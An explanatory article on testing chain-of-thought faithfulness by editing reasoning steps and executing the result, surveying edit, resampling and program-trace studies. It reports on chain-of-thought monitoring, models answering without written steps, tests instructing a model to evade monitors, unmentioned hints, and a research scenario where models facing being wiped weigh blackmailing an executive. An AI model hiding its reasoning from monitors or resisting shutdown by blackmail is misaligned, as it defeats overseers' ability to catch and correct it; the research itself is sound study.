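# Testing the reasoning steps of language models by editing them and executing the result

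## What it means to test a reasoning step by changing it

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Users can prompt for one with an instruction such as "think step by step", and many recent models write one without prompting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reasoning models that learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought. In a simple example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the square of the hypotenuse is 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30.

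The model may not have used these written steps to reach 30. It may have found the answer some other way inside the network and written the steps alongside. An evaluator can test this by changing a step and seeing what the model then answers. Suppose the evaluator replaces the hypotenuse of 13 with 16 and has the model finish from there. If the model gets its final answer by adding the three written sides, the answer should now be 33. When each step is tied to something a computer can run, such as a line of a program or a logical formula, the evaluator can work out the new answer exactly, even for problems much harder to follow than this one.

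This matters to developers because they monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Mikulik, Tomek Korbak and many others, had recommended research into such monitoring but warned that it may be fragile. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's monitorability (the extent to which monitors can catch a system that misbehaves) was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

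### Correct, valid, consistent, faithful

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, illustrate their experiments on program traces with a very small Python function:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

Suppose a model has to work out f(3). It first writes a trace, an ordered record of steps and intermediate values (x = 3, then y = 4), and then writes its final answer, 8.

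A response like this can have four properties that are easily confused. The answer is correct if it equals what the function returns, here 8. The steps are valid if each follows from the code and the steps before it, as y = 4 follows from x = 3. The response has pre-edit consistency if the answer follows from the model's own trace, even if the trace is wrong. Here, that means doubling the written y gives the written answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

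An evaluator can read correctness, validity and consistency straight off the text. They come apart easily, as some possible responses to f(3) show:

| Value of y in the trace | Final answer | Answer correct? | Steps valid? | Answer consistent with trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 10 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | 8 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 9 | no | yes | no |

The table has no column for faithfulness because it can't be determined from the text. A model that writes y = 5 and answers 10 may have doubled its mistake, in which case the trace is a faithful record of a wrong calculation. A model that writes y = 4 and answers 8 may have worked out 8 directly from the code and written the line about y only because the prompt asked for a trace. The response with y = 5 and the answer 8 is more informative. Doubling 5 does not produce 8, so unless the model reached 8 by a lucky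 mistake, the answer came at least partly from somewhere other than the trace.

Barez and colleagues call this pattern silent error correction and cite work by Iván Arcuschin and others that documented it. In their example, a model computes a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds a hypotenuse of 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. A reader who followed the written steps literally would not get the model's answer.

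Papers use these terms differently. Somov and colleagues call pre-edit consistency "in-distribution faithfulness" and also describe it as self-consistency, a term that elsewhere usually means agreement among several sampled answers. Barez and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" only if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. Under this stricter definition, a chain with a wrong step cannot be faithful. The narrower sense, which does not require sound steps, is more useful for testing because it lets an evaluator say that a model faithfully followed its own wrong step.

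### Why agreement proves so little

A model can write a plausible trace and still rely on a shortcut from the input, as Somov and colleagues point out. Suppose the task is to compute 2(x + 1), and a correct trace first computes y = x + 1. One model doubles the value of y in its trace, while another ignores the trace and computes 2(x + 1) directly from the question. As long as the trace is correct, both models give the same answer for every x. An evaluator could run them on a million inputs and find that the answer always agrees with the trace, even though only one model uses it.

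A model's own mistakes help a little, because they make y differ from x + 1. But they may be rare in tasks the model does well, and they are hard to interpret. A model that computes 3 + 1 as 5 may make the same mistake twice, once when it writes the trace and once when it works out the answer directly. Its answer of 10 would then match the trace without being derived from it. If the evaluator sets y by hand, a repeated mistake can no longer explain why the trace and answer agree, because the model didn't calculate the value. With y set to 7, a model answers 14 if it doubles the written value and 8 if it works from the question.

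The same point can be put as a causal picture. One arrow runs from the question to the steps, and another from the steps to the answer. There is also a direct path, an arrow from the question straight to the answer. Bypass is the case in which the model reaches its answer along the direct path, without using the written steps. Editing a step cuts the arrow from the question to that step, because the evaluator now decides the step's value. Somov and colleagues write this as do(M = M\*), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where M is the original trace and M\* the edited one. The question stays as it was, so a change in the answer must have come through the steps, provided that the model's output does not vary at random from one run to the next. (They turned off random sampling for this reason.)

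A model can take the direct path only on problems it can solve without writing anything down. These include f(3) and, for recent models, much harder problems. According to a Chinese press report on AISI's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was an estimated 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026), treats this ability to answer without written reasoning as one of two proxies for monitorability. The other is the model's control over what its chain of thought contains. The team calls both proxies imperfect, but takes them together to indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as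 they grow more capable. A model that can skip the steps may still use them when they are there, but its ability to skip them makes agreement between steps and answer even weaker evidence that the answer depended on the steps.

The causal picture also helps to interpret a well-known series of experiments on hints. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were incomplete, because they left out a cause of the answer. The steps they did contain were not necessarily idle, since a hint can affect the answer directly or through the steps. Exame also reports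 that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed under other measures of faithfulness. Counting mentions measures what a model discloses, but to learn whether the model uses a given step, an evaluator has to intervene on that step. Barez and colleagues include such counterfactual interventions among the methods they want researchers to develop. Their informal criterion is already close to the edit test: if an assertion can be turned into its opposite and the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant to the answer.

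### Changing y to 7

An edit is a deliberate change to one step, value, operator or premise, with the rest held fixed. In the example from Somov and colleagues, the edit replaces y = 4 with y = 7 and leaves x = 3 unchanged.

The evaluator next uses an executor to work out what follows from the change. The executor is the interpreter, solver or graph evaluator that computes results from the steps, in this case Python. It performs a replay, recomputing everything that depends on the edited item and leaving the rest unchanged. The line that returns y * 2 runs again because the return value depends on y. The line y = x + 1 does not run again, since it would overwrite the 7 with a 4 and undo the edit. The replay gives 7 × 2 = 14, which is the implied answer.

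The model then receives the same function and call f(3), followed by a prewritten start to its response, which consists of the trace with y = 7 and then the words "Final Answer:". The model has only the value left to write, so it cannot first produce a new trace that restores the 4. Let C be the executor, Y the model's answer before the edit and Y\* its answer afterwards. Pre-edit consistency is the condition C(M) = Y, and compliance is the condition C(M\*) = Y\*. In the example, C(M) is 8 and C(M\*) is 14.

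An exact target matters because a changed answer alone does not show that the model followed the edited step. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered free-text chains of thought in 2023, they could see whether the answer changed, but prose does not generally determine what the new answer should be. A change from 8 to 9 would show that the edit affected the model, but not that the model had doubled y.

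If the model answers 14, it complies. The question alone gives 8, and a model would probably not reach 14 without reading the 7 and doubling it. An answer of 14 is therefore good evidence that the written value of y can affect the answer. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the written value affected the answer in the original run, because a model could work out 8 from the code when nothing looks odd and still use a 7 that someone has inserted.

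If the model answers 8, its answer has not followed the edit. There are at least two possible explanations. The obvious one is bypass. The model might also have noticed that the edited trace contradicts the code, because x = 3 and y = x + 1 do not give y = 7, and recomputed y. It would then have taken account of the trace before rejecting it. Somov and colleagues raise a similar possibility, noting that a model may treat the conflict as an inconsistency in the prompt and not as a signal to follow the edited version. We cannot tell from a single answer of 8 which explanation is right.

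The correct value of f(3) is still 8 after the edit, so a model gets the function wrong by following the edit and right by ignoring it. Compliance therefore does not measure skill. Accuracy did not track faithfulness in the experiments either. Of the four benchmarks that Somov and colleagues used, a fact-checking set had both the highest accuracy and the widest gap between consistency before and after the edit.

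Any other number needs a closer look. An answer of 7 would suggest that the model copied the edited value and forgot to double it. An answer of 16 would fit a model that added 1 to the 7 before doubling. In both cases the model seems to have used the edited value but calculated wrongly. This failure is different from bypass, though a simple score would count them the same. The distinction hardly matters when the only remaining step is doubling, but with a trace of fifteen steps, a model may well fail to give the answer the edit implies because the remaining computation is too hard for it.

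To separate miscalculation from bypass, Somov and colleagues also ran a version in which a tool computes the answer. The model passes its trace to the tool, which does the remaining computation, and the tool's result counts as the model's answer. A model that passes on the trace with y = 7 gets 14 even if it is bad at arithmetic, while one that passes on y = 4 has put the old value back. Small models sometimes fail only because they cannot produce the tool call in the required format. The tool also prevents the model from answering directly, so a model that passes on the 7 here may still bypass its trace when it answers alone.

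## How rewriting steps as text distorts the test

Earlier researchers edited chains of thought as prose. They cut a chain short, corrupted a sentence or swapped in a different chain, then checked whether the answer changed. These experiments gave good evidence that a model's answer sometimes doesn't depend on its written steps. But editing prose distorts the results in several ways, which is much of the reason for using steps that a computer can run.

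### Cutting, corrupting and replacing chains

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. In one test, the researchers cut the chain after each sentence in turn and prompted the model to answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version written by a language model, discarded the sentences after it, and had the original model continue from the mistake. They also had a model reword the beginning of the chain and, in a separate test, replaced the whole chain with rows of dots.

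The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not seem to explain why reasoning helps. Rewording made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model's choice of words carried useful hidden information. The effect of cuts and mistakes varied greatly from task to task. Having the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the larger one. This fits with bypass, since a model that can already answer directly needs its steps less.

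Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, replaced the whole chain. They had GPT-4 alter each question and removed the bad alterations by hand. A model then wrote a chain of thought for the altered question, and they placed this chain under the original question. In one example, the original question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune. For the altered question, the model explained that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea.

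They measured how much accuracy fell when the model received the wrong chain:

indirect effect = accuracy with the original chain − accuracy with the swapped chain

A large indirect effect suggests that the answer depends on the steps. The direct effect is the fall in accuracy when the question changes and the original chain stays in place. Both effects varied widely across twelve models and three tasks. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received a chain written for another question.

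### Planting a misleading argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied a similar idea to newer models that write long reasoning by default. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven tasks, including code, mathematics, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 then screened the arguments and rejected 1,313 of 8,499. Because o3 worked from the problem alone, the arguments are not edited versions of the tested model's own reasoning. Han and colleagues insert the argument just after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there.

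To score the result, o3 reads each part of a response and records which answer it supports. A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Its ordinary response is consistent. The reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all support the same answer, or the response openly explains why it changes course.
- Its response after the planted argument is consistent in the same sense.
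- The planted argument has an effect, so that either the new reasoning or the new final answer supports something different from before.

Han and colleagues score only cases where the planted argument opposes the model's original reasoning. Under this scoring, a model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer is consistent but shows no effect, so it counts as unfaithful.

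The twelve open models they tested were faithful in about 50% of the scored cases. Qwen3-32B did best, at 73%, and Magistral-Small worst, at 26%. The most common failure was an inconsistent response after the planted argument, such as reasoning that supports one answer followed by a different answer with no explanation. For two families of small models, the researchers also compared versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, with versions that had reinforcement learning as well. The versions with reinforcement learning were faithful less often, at 46% compared with 60% in one family and 51% compared with 61% in the other.

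The models were least faithful on code (24%) and mathematics (28%), compared with 70% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct local errors to finish a code or mathematics task, which makes unexplained corrections more likely. The planted arguments for these two tasks were also the least reliable, which may have contributed to the low scores. Graduate students reviewed a sample of the arguments, making 20 judgments per task. They accepted the argument in all 20 judgments for each of three tasks, including law, but in only 15 for mathematics and 13 for code. On code, the two reviewers of each item agreed only half the time.

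### No known right answer after the edit

Even in prose, an edit sometimes implies a definite answer. In one question used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplies the two figures and correctly answers 7.2%. A mistake planted in its reasoning then changes 24% to 20%. Continuing from the mistake, the model calculates 20% of 30% as 6%, which is not among the choices, and then picks 4.67%.

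Lanham and colleagues cite this as an example of the model picking the nearest choice, which they say it often does in such cases. But 7.2% is slightly nearer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the nearest choice, it would have repeated its original answer, and the test would have registered no change even though the model had followed the mistake to 6%.

Here, a reader can at least work out that the edit implies 6%. Another of their questions is about what light and sound have in common, and one reasoning step is that sound waves travel through matter while light can cross a vacuum. If an evaluator changed this step so that sound can also cross a vacuum, no rule would determine which choice the model should pick.

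Without an answer implied by the edited steps, researchers must use cruder scores. Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer. Paul and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a model that followed the swapped chain from one that became confused. Han and colleagues planted arguments that each lead to a particular wrong answer, but their score counts any change of answer as an effect. In their code task, the final program counts as incorrect if it fails a single test, so a program with an unrelated bug gets the same label as one that carries out the planted mistake.

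### Later steps that still contain the old value

If the evaluator changes 24% to 20% in the Huhulian example and nothing else, the next sentence still multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and the last one still gives choice D. If the model then answers D, its answer may not depend on the reasoning at all, or it may be copied from the last line. To keep the chain consistent, the evaluator has to find and rewrite every sentence that depends on the edited figure.

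Lanham and colleagues ran into this problem in their rewording test. The model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of the chain, so rewording the whole chain would have revealed the answer. They therefore reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest. Similarly, when they planted a mistake in a chain, they discarded everything after it.

This removes the old value but gives up control over the later steps. The model may write 24% again in its next sentence, undoing the edit before it reaches its answer. An unchanged answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model ignored its chain. Paul and colleagues avoided leftover values by swapping in entire chains written for the altered question. But this changes every step at once, so it cannot show which step mattered.

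### Wording the model would not have produced

A planted sentence may also have little effect because it does not fit the text around it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* by inserting sentences from different sources into chains of thought. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

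Macar and colleagues' main test case is a fictional blackmail scenario in which a model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. They ran the blackmail experiments on four openly available reasoning models: qwen-32b, qwen3-235b-a22b, a Llama-based Nemotron model and deepseek-r1-0528. They also used a related scenario about whistleblowing.

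The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took the rest from other models' chains and from different runs of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they stopped a chain at the chosen point and had the model write many possible continuations. They then used a program that compares sentences numerically to select the continuations close to the intended meaning.

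The off-policy sentences had effects near zero on how often the model resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled ones had much larger effects, up to a 100% reduction for some targets. In one run, after the model noted that only the executive could start the wipe, the researchers inserted a handwritten sentence expressing uncertainty. The model ignored it and went on discussing the executive's keycard. In another run, the model had speculated that someone else might have the passcode. After a resampled sentence in which it called this speculative, the model dropped the idea and considered writing to the board.

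Macar and colleagues also looked at the text immediately around each insertion. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning, including results from a separate experiment on mathematics problems:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's chain | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
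| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences least often, but in mathematics it ignored them most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The finding that artificial edits barely work may therefore not apply to tests built on arithmetic or code. However, resampling still did slightly better on another measure of the same mathematics experiment, which scores the size of the local effect from 0 to 5. Resampled sentences averaged 3.84 and handwritten ones 3.49.

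It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from wording. A resampled sentence responds to the idea just before it, while a handwritten expression of doubt is usually generic, so the resampled sentence may have more effect because it is more relevant. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write sentences with access to the probabilities that the model assigned to words. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so making a sentence likely was not enough to close the gap. The main result held when they moved the insertions from influential positions to random ones.

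Han and colleagues found a more obvious form of the problem when they tested commercial models, whose developers often make it hard for outsiders to edit the reasoning directly. The researchers put the planted argument in the conversation instead, and the models frequently treated it as something the user had written.

### A visible clash with the question

The figure is 24% in the Huhulian question but 20% in the planted step, so a model can identify the error by checking the question. The chain about Neptune conflicts with its question even more obviously, because it does not discuss Vulcan at all. A model that answers "no" to the question about Vulcan may have processed the chain and treated it as irrelevant rather than ignored it.

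This affects comparisons between models, because a more capable model is more likely to notice the clash. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Paul and colleagues measured an indirect effect of 56 percentage points for ChatGPT and 21 for GPT-4. They looked at the responses and found that GPT-4 treated the swapped steps as incorrect and wrote correct ones. Its low score therefore reflects at least some checking of the steps, and it is debatable whether ignoring a false step is a fault.

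The planted arguments in the benchmark by Han and colleagues are subtler, since GPT-5 rejected any whose flaw was too obvious, but they still lead to answers that the problem does not support. Two of the model families, gpt-oss and Magistral, often became inconsistent right where the planted argument ended and their own reasoning began. Either the flaw or the unfamiliar text could have caused this, and the benchmark has no condition that distinguishes between them.

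### Remedies that stay in text

Resampling deals with the wording, but reasoning models often restate a point after an evaluator has removed it. Macar and colleagues extended resampling to handle this. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for anything close in meaning. If they find a match, they resample again from there. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. To measure the sentence's influence, they compare the outcomes of runs that contain it with those of runs in which the idea never reappears.

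In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. A test that removed each sentence only once had given all types of sentence roughly similar importance.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence in their main analysis. It also limits the evaluator to edits that the model might have made itself. In the earlier Python function, where x = 3 and y = x + 1, a competent model will write y = 4 in practically every sample, so an evaluator who wants to test y = 7 could need a huge number of samples to get it. Even a successful resample has no implied answer to check the model's answer against, so the evaluator measures a shift in how often each outcome occurs.

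*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to correct for bias in a model that judges chains of thought. Such a judge tends to rate its own writing highly, so a high score may be weak evidence of good reasoning. The method borrows the idea of an instrumental variable from statistics. An instrumental variable is a source of variation that changes the thing under study but has no connection with the hidden bias. Here, it is an error that the evaluator introduces on purpose.

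They cut a chain after one of its steps and have a model write a flawed continuation from the same beginning. In one example, triangle DEF has a right angle at E, EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7. The original continuation correctly divides EF by the hypotenuse DF, finds DF = 10, and gets DE = √51 by the Pythagorean theorem. The flawed one divides EF by DE instead and gets DE = 10. The judge then chooses the continuation it considers better. Since a model wrote both, and both follow the same opening, neither should have the advantage of a more familiar style.

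The score F is the share of these comparisons in which the judge prefers the original. A five-step chain can be cut in four places. With two kinds of error at each cut, the judge makes eight comparisons. If it prefers the original in six, F is 0.75. Sun and colleagues multiply F by a second score, C, which measures the judge's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer. If C is 0.8, the chain's overall score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

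F measures whether the steps are correct and follow from one another, which is closer to validity than to faithfulness, the term Sun and colleagues use. A model could write flawless steps, ignore them when answering, and still get a perfect score. The method is useful for choosing the best of several chains, but it does not test whether the answer changes accordingly when the steps are edited. Asking a model to write an error may also distort the scores, because the model might change its style in ways the judge can detect.

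### What grounding repairs

Grounding ties each step to an expression that a computer can run. The executor can then compute the missing right answer, and replaying the steps removes old values.

Wording is less of a problem if the model writes its steps in a fixed template. Changing "y = 4" to "y = 7" alters one character and keeps the style, though the model would not have written 7 itself. The edited trace also still conflicts with the code in the question, and the model can check one against the other.

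| Fault of text edits | Resampling from the model | Flawed continuations for a judge | Grounded steps in a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known right answer after the edit | Remains; gives only a shift in outcomes | Remains; the judge compares reasoning, not answers | Settled by the executor |
| Later steps contain the old value | Reduced; repeated resampling catches values that return | Avoided; the model rewrites everything after the cut | Settled by replay |
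| Wording the model would not have produced | Largely removed | Reduced; a model writes both versions, but one on request | Reduced; only the edited item changes |
| Visible clash with the question | Less common, but few false values are available to test | Remains; the judge is meant to notice the error | Remains |

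## Choosing tasks and trace formats that can be executed

Grounding is easiest when the steps have an executable form from the start. An evaluator can write a program or graph first and generate the question from it. The model can instead write a program or a set of logical formulas, which an interpreter or solver runs to produce the answer. The model can also write its reasoning like a program's log, with named steps, inputs and outputs, even though no program runs. All three approaches avoid translating free prose into code afterwards, which introduces further errors. They differ in how many questions they cover, how exactly an evaluator can edit a step, and how much they change the model's usual way of reasoning.

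### Tasks generated from a known structure

The function f in the earlier example is defined before the model writes anything, so the evaluator can compute every intermediate value without relying on the model. The same is true of ProntoQA, a set of synthetic logic questions about invented creatures, and of word problems generated from a graph of arithmetic dependencies.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, used eight computational tasks to check long chains of thought automatically. One is the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They chose tasks that have a controllable length and a standard solving procedure made up of small steps. Their instructions to the model fix the notation for each step. In the 24 Game, a model writes an attempt as "ATTEMPT(12 + 13 - 8 + 2) == 19". A simple text-processing program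 can then compare the model's trace with one generated by code.

Lu and colleagues define a problem by its possible states, a starting state, a set of goals and a function T. T(s′, s) is 1 if the rules allow a direct step from s′ to s, and 0 otherwise. A trace is valid if T is 1 for every pair of consecutive states. If the task is to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, the attempt 8 + 8 + 8 reaches 24 but breaks the rules by reusing the 8, so a checker can reject it without interpreting any prose. The checker can also detect a final result that doesn't match the trace, which is a failure of pre-edit consistency.

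Control over length matters because short problems can hide unreliable reasoning. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a search through a branching tree of depth d that contains m solutions. If q is the chance that the model skips nothing at a given branching, its chance of finding a solution is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and four solutions, the model succeeds 99.9% of the time at depth 5 but only 29% at depth 50. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although their paths overlap in a real tree. Short problems also make bypass easier.

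Generated tasks allow precise edits because the evaluator can replace any state with another and have the code compute the rest. But they cover only problems that someone can generate, and models don't always keep to the notation. In one attempt at the 24 Game, the open model QwQ-32B wrote loose prose with expressions such as "12 / something", which no executor can run. It then repeated itself 90 times until it reached its output limit.

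### Programs and formulas written by the model

To cover questions that people have written in ordinary language, the model itself can write the executable form. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, turn word problems into Python programs. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. A shortened version of the program is:

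```
start = 23
price = 3
spent = 5 * price
answer = start - spent
```

Python runs the program and returns 8. If an evaluator changes the price to 4 and runs it again, the implied answer is 3.

This approach solved 72.0% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 65.6% when the same model used an ordinary chain of thought. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, the gap widened to 61.2% against 23.1%. They examined 25 cases in which the model reasoned in prose, and in 16 it wrote nearly the same steps for the large numbers as for the small ones. This suggests that the errors were mostly in the arithmetic rather than in the choice of what to calculate.

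In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) added comments that explain the program. In these comments, their model divides the question into numbered subquestions and gives, for each one, the supporting text and the earlier subquestions it depends on. For a question about three cars in a parking lot and two more that arrive, the third comment, on the total, includes "depends on 1, 2". An evaluator replaying the program should work out the dependencies from the code rather than from these comments, because nothing in the main experiments forces the two to match.

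They also used trace formats other than Python. For a story in which Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, the model writes the two relations as expressions, and a small solver combines "son" and "daughter" into "grandson". If the evaluator changes Dorothy from Gabrielle's daughter to her sister, the implied answer becomes "nephew". With Codex, the method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten data sets.

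Some logic problems are hard to write as a sequence of calculations, because they require hypotheses, case analysis or elimination. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, therefore had the model describe only the problem, as facts, rules and a query, and left the reasoning to a solver. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) includes an example in the style of ProntoQA. Its main part states that Stella is a dumpus and that dumpuses are never red, and the query is whether it follows that Stella isn't red. In simpler notation:

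```
dumpus(Stella)
dumpus(x) → not red(x)
Query: not red(Stella)
```

The solver confirms the query. If the evaluator changes the rule so that every dumpus is red, the solver rejects the query. Changing another rule in the problem, that impuses are not feisty, does not affect the answer. Edits to such a problem change its premises. The intermediate steps belong to the solver's proof, and the model may never have written them.

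### What running the program guarantees

In the earlier notation, M is the model's intermediate text (here, its program), C is the executor (here, an interpreter) and Y is the answer. The system gets Y by running M, so Y = C(M) always holds. With an ordinary chain of thought, the answer is not guaranteed to follow from the text. In an example that Lyu and colleagues reproduce, the model is asked how many Lego sets a boy still has. Its chain of thought ends with a total of $200, but it answers 0.

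The guarantee also makes the edit test trivial for the whole system. If an evaluator changes M to M\*, the interpreter returns C(M\*), so compliance is perfect however the model works. To test the model itself, the evaluator has to remove the interpreter and ask the model for the edited program's result, as Somov and colleagues did with their traces. The model then needs to be good enough at running code. When Gao and colleagues had Codex both write the program and work out its result, accuracy on GSM8K was only 23.2%, so testing that model on edited programs would mostly have measured its arithmetic.

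*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) divides symbolic reasoning into planning, in which a model turns the question into a formal specification, and execution, in which a model or solver works out the answer. The guarantee covers only execution. Another problem in *PAL* is to count the vegetables in a list of furniture, kitchen appliances and food. The correct program lists two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, a cabbage and two onions, and adds them up to 7. If the model left out the cabbage, Python would return 6. The model decides what counts as a vegetable while writing the program, and running the code cannot check that decision.

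Pan and colleagues measured how often GPT-4's formulas ran and how often the ones that ran gave the correct answer. Their datasets included ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, which contain mostly artificial problems. They also included FOLIO, which experts wrote, and AR-LSAT, which comes from law school admission tests.

| Data set | Formulas that ran | Correct answers among those that ran |
|---|---|---|
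| ProntoQA | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| LogicalDeduction | 100% | 87.6% |
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 60.0% |

On ProntoQA, all the formulas ran, but about one answer in six was wrong. With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4 got 98.8% right. Since the solver applies fixed rules, most errors probably come from the translation. In one case, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote a constraint that put Dan and Eve in the wrong order. The share of correct translations may be lower than the table suggests, because all the questions were multiple-choice and a wrong formula can lead to the right choice by luck.

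Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the model so it could correct its formulas. On FOLIO, this raised the share of executable formulas from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on the executable ones fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can reveal a formula that breaks the grammar of the logical language, but not a grammatical formula that means the wrong thing.

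They describe the reasoning as faithful as long as the formulation is correct. The solver needs a correct formulation to answer the original question reliably, but its answer follows from the formulas even if the formulation is wrong. Lyu and colleagues are clearer on this point, noting that their method can reveal the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones. They also do not claim that the way the model writes the program is interpretable. A model could guess that Olivia has $8 left and write the one-line program "answer = 8". The answer would follow from the program, but the program would not show how the model reached 8.

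More recent work has the same limit. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) uses an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Its inference is deterministic once the symbolic program is correct, but the model can still make mistakes when translating the problem into that program. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that translation can lose information needed to solve a problem, and that a solver's search can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity.

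One remedy it describes is to translate the question several times, run each version and take the most common answer. This complicates an edit test because, if two of three translations still contain the old value, their result can remain the most common and leave the system's answer unchanged. An evaluator should either edit one translation and use its result, or make the same edit in all of them.

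### Traces in the form of a program's log

Many questions need a step that nobody can easily program, such as recognising which sport an athlete plays. Program Trace Prompting, which Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, introduced, keeps the layout of a program for such questions but leaves every step to the model. One of their tasks is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They prepare the prompt as follows:

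1. They write a small Python program that solves only the few examples in the prompt. Its function "sport_for" simply looks up the names and phrases from those examples in a short list.
2. They run the program, which prints a log of each function call and the value it returned.
3. They put these sample logs into a document that describes each function and its input and output types. They leave out the code itself.
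4. They give the model this document with a new question and ask it to predict what the program would print.

For a sentence in which the footballer Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown, a correct trace includes this call:

```
Calling sport_for('Santi Cazorla')...
...sport_for returned 'soccer'
```

A second call to the same function finds that touchdowns belong to American football and rugby. A third call, to "consistent_sports", takes the two results as inputs and returns False, because they don't match.

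A parser matches each line that begins with "Calling" to the line that gives the returned value. Cohen and Cohen tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. On average, 99.3% of calls were well formed, and the model never invented a function name. The same Anthropic model averaged 86.4% correct answers with the traces and 85.5% with ordinary chains of thought, but many smaller models did worse with the traces.

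The format makes it easier to locate mistakes. If the model wrongly records that Cazorla plays rugby and then reasonably finds this consistent with a touchdown, only the first step is wrong. In another example, the first step correctly returns "soccer", but the later call receives "rugby". Each step looks fine on its own, and the error is non-local because it lies in the link between them. Among traces that led to a wrong answer, 78% had a clearly wrong step and the other 22% had a non-local error, most often a value copied from the wrong place. Such errors are directly relevant to edit tests because the model continues without using the value it has just written.

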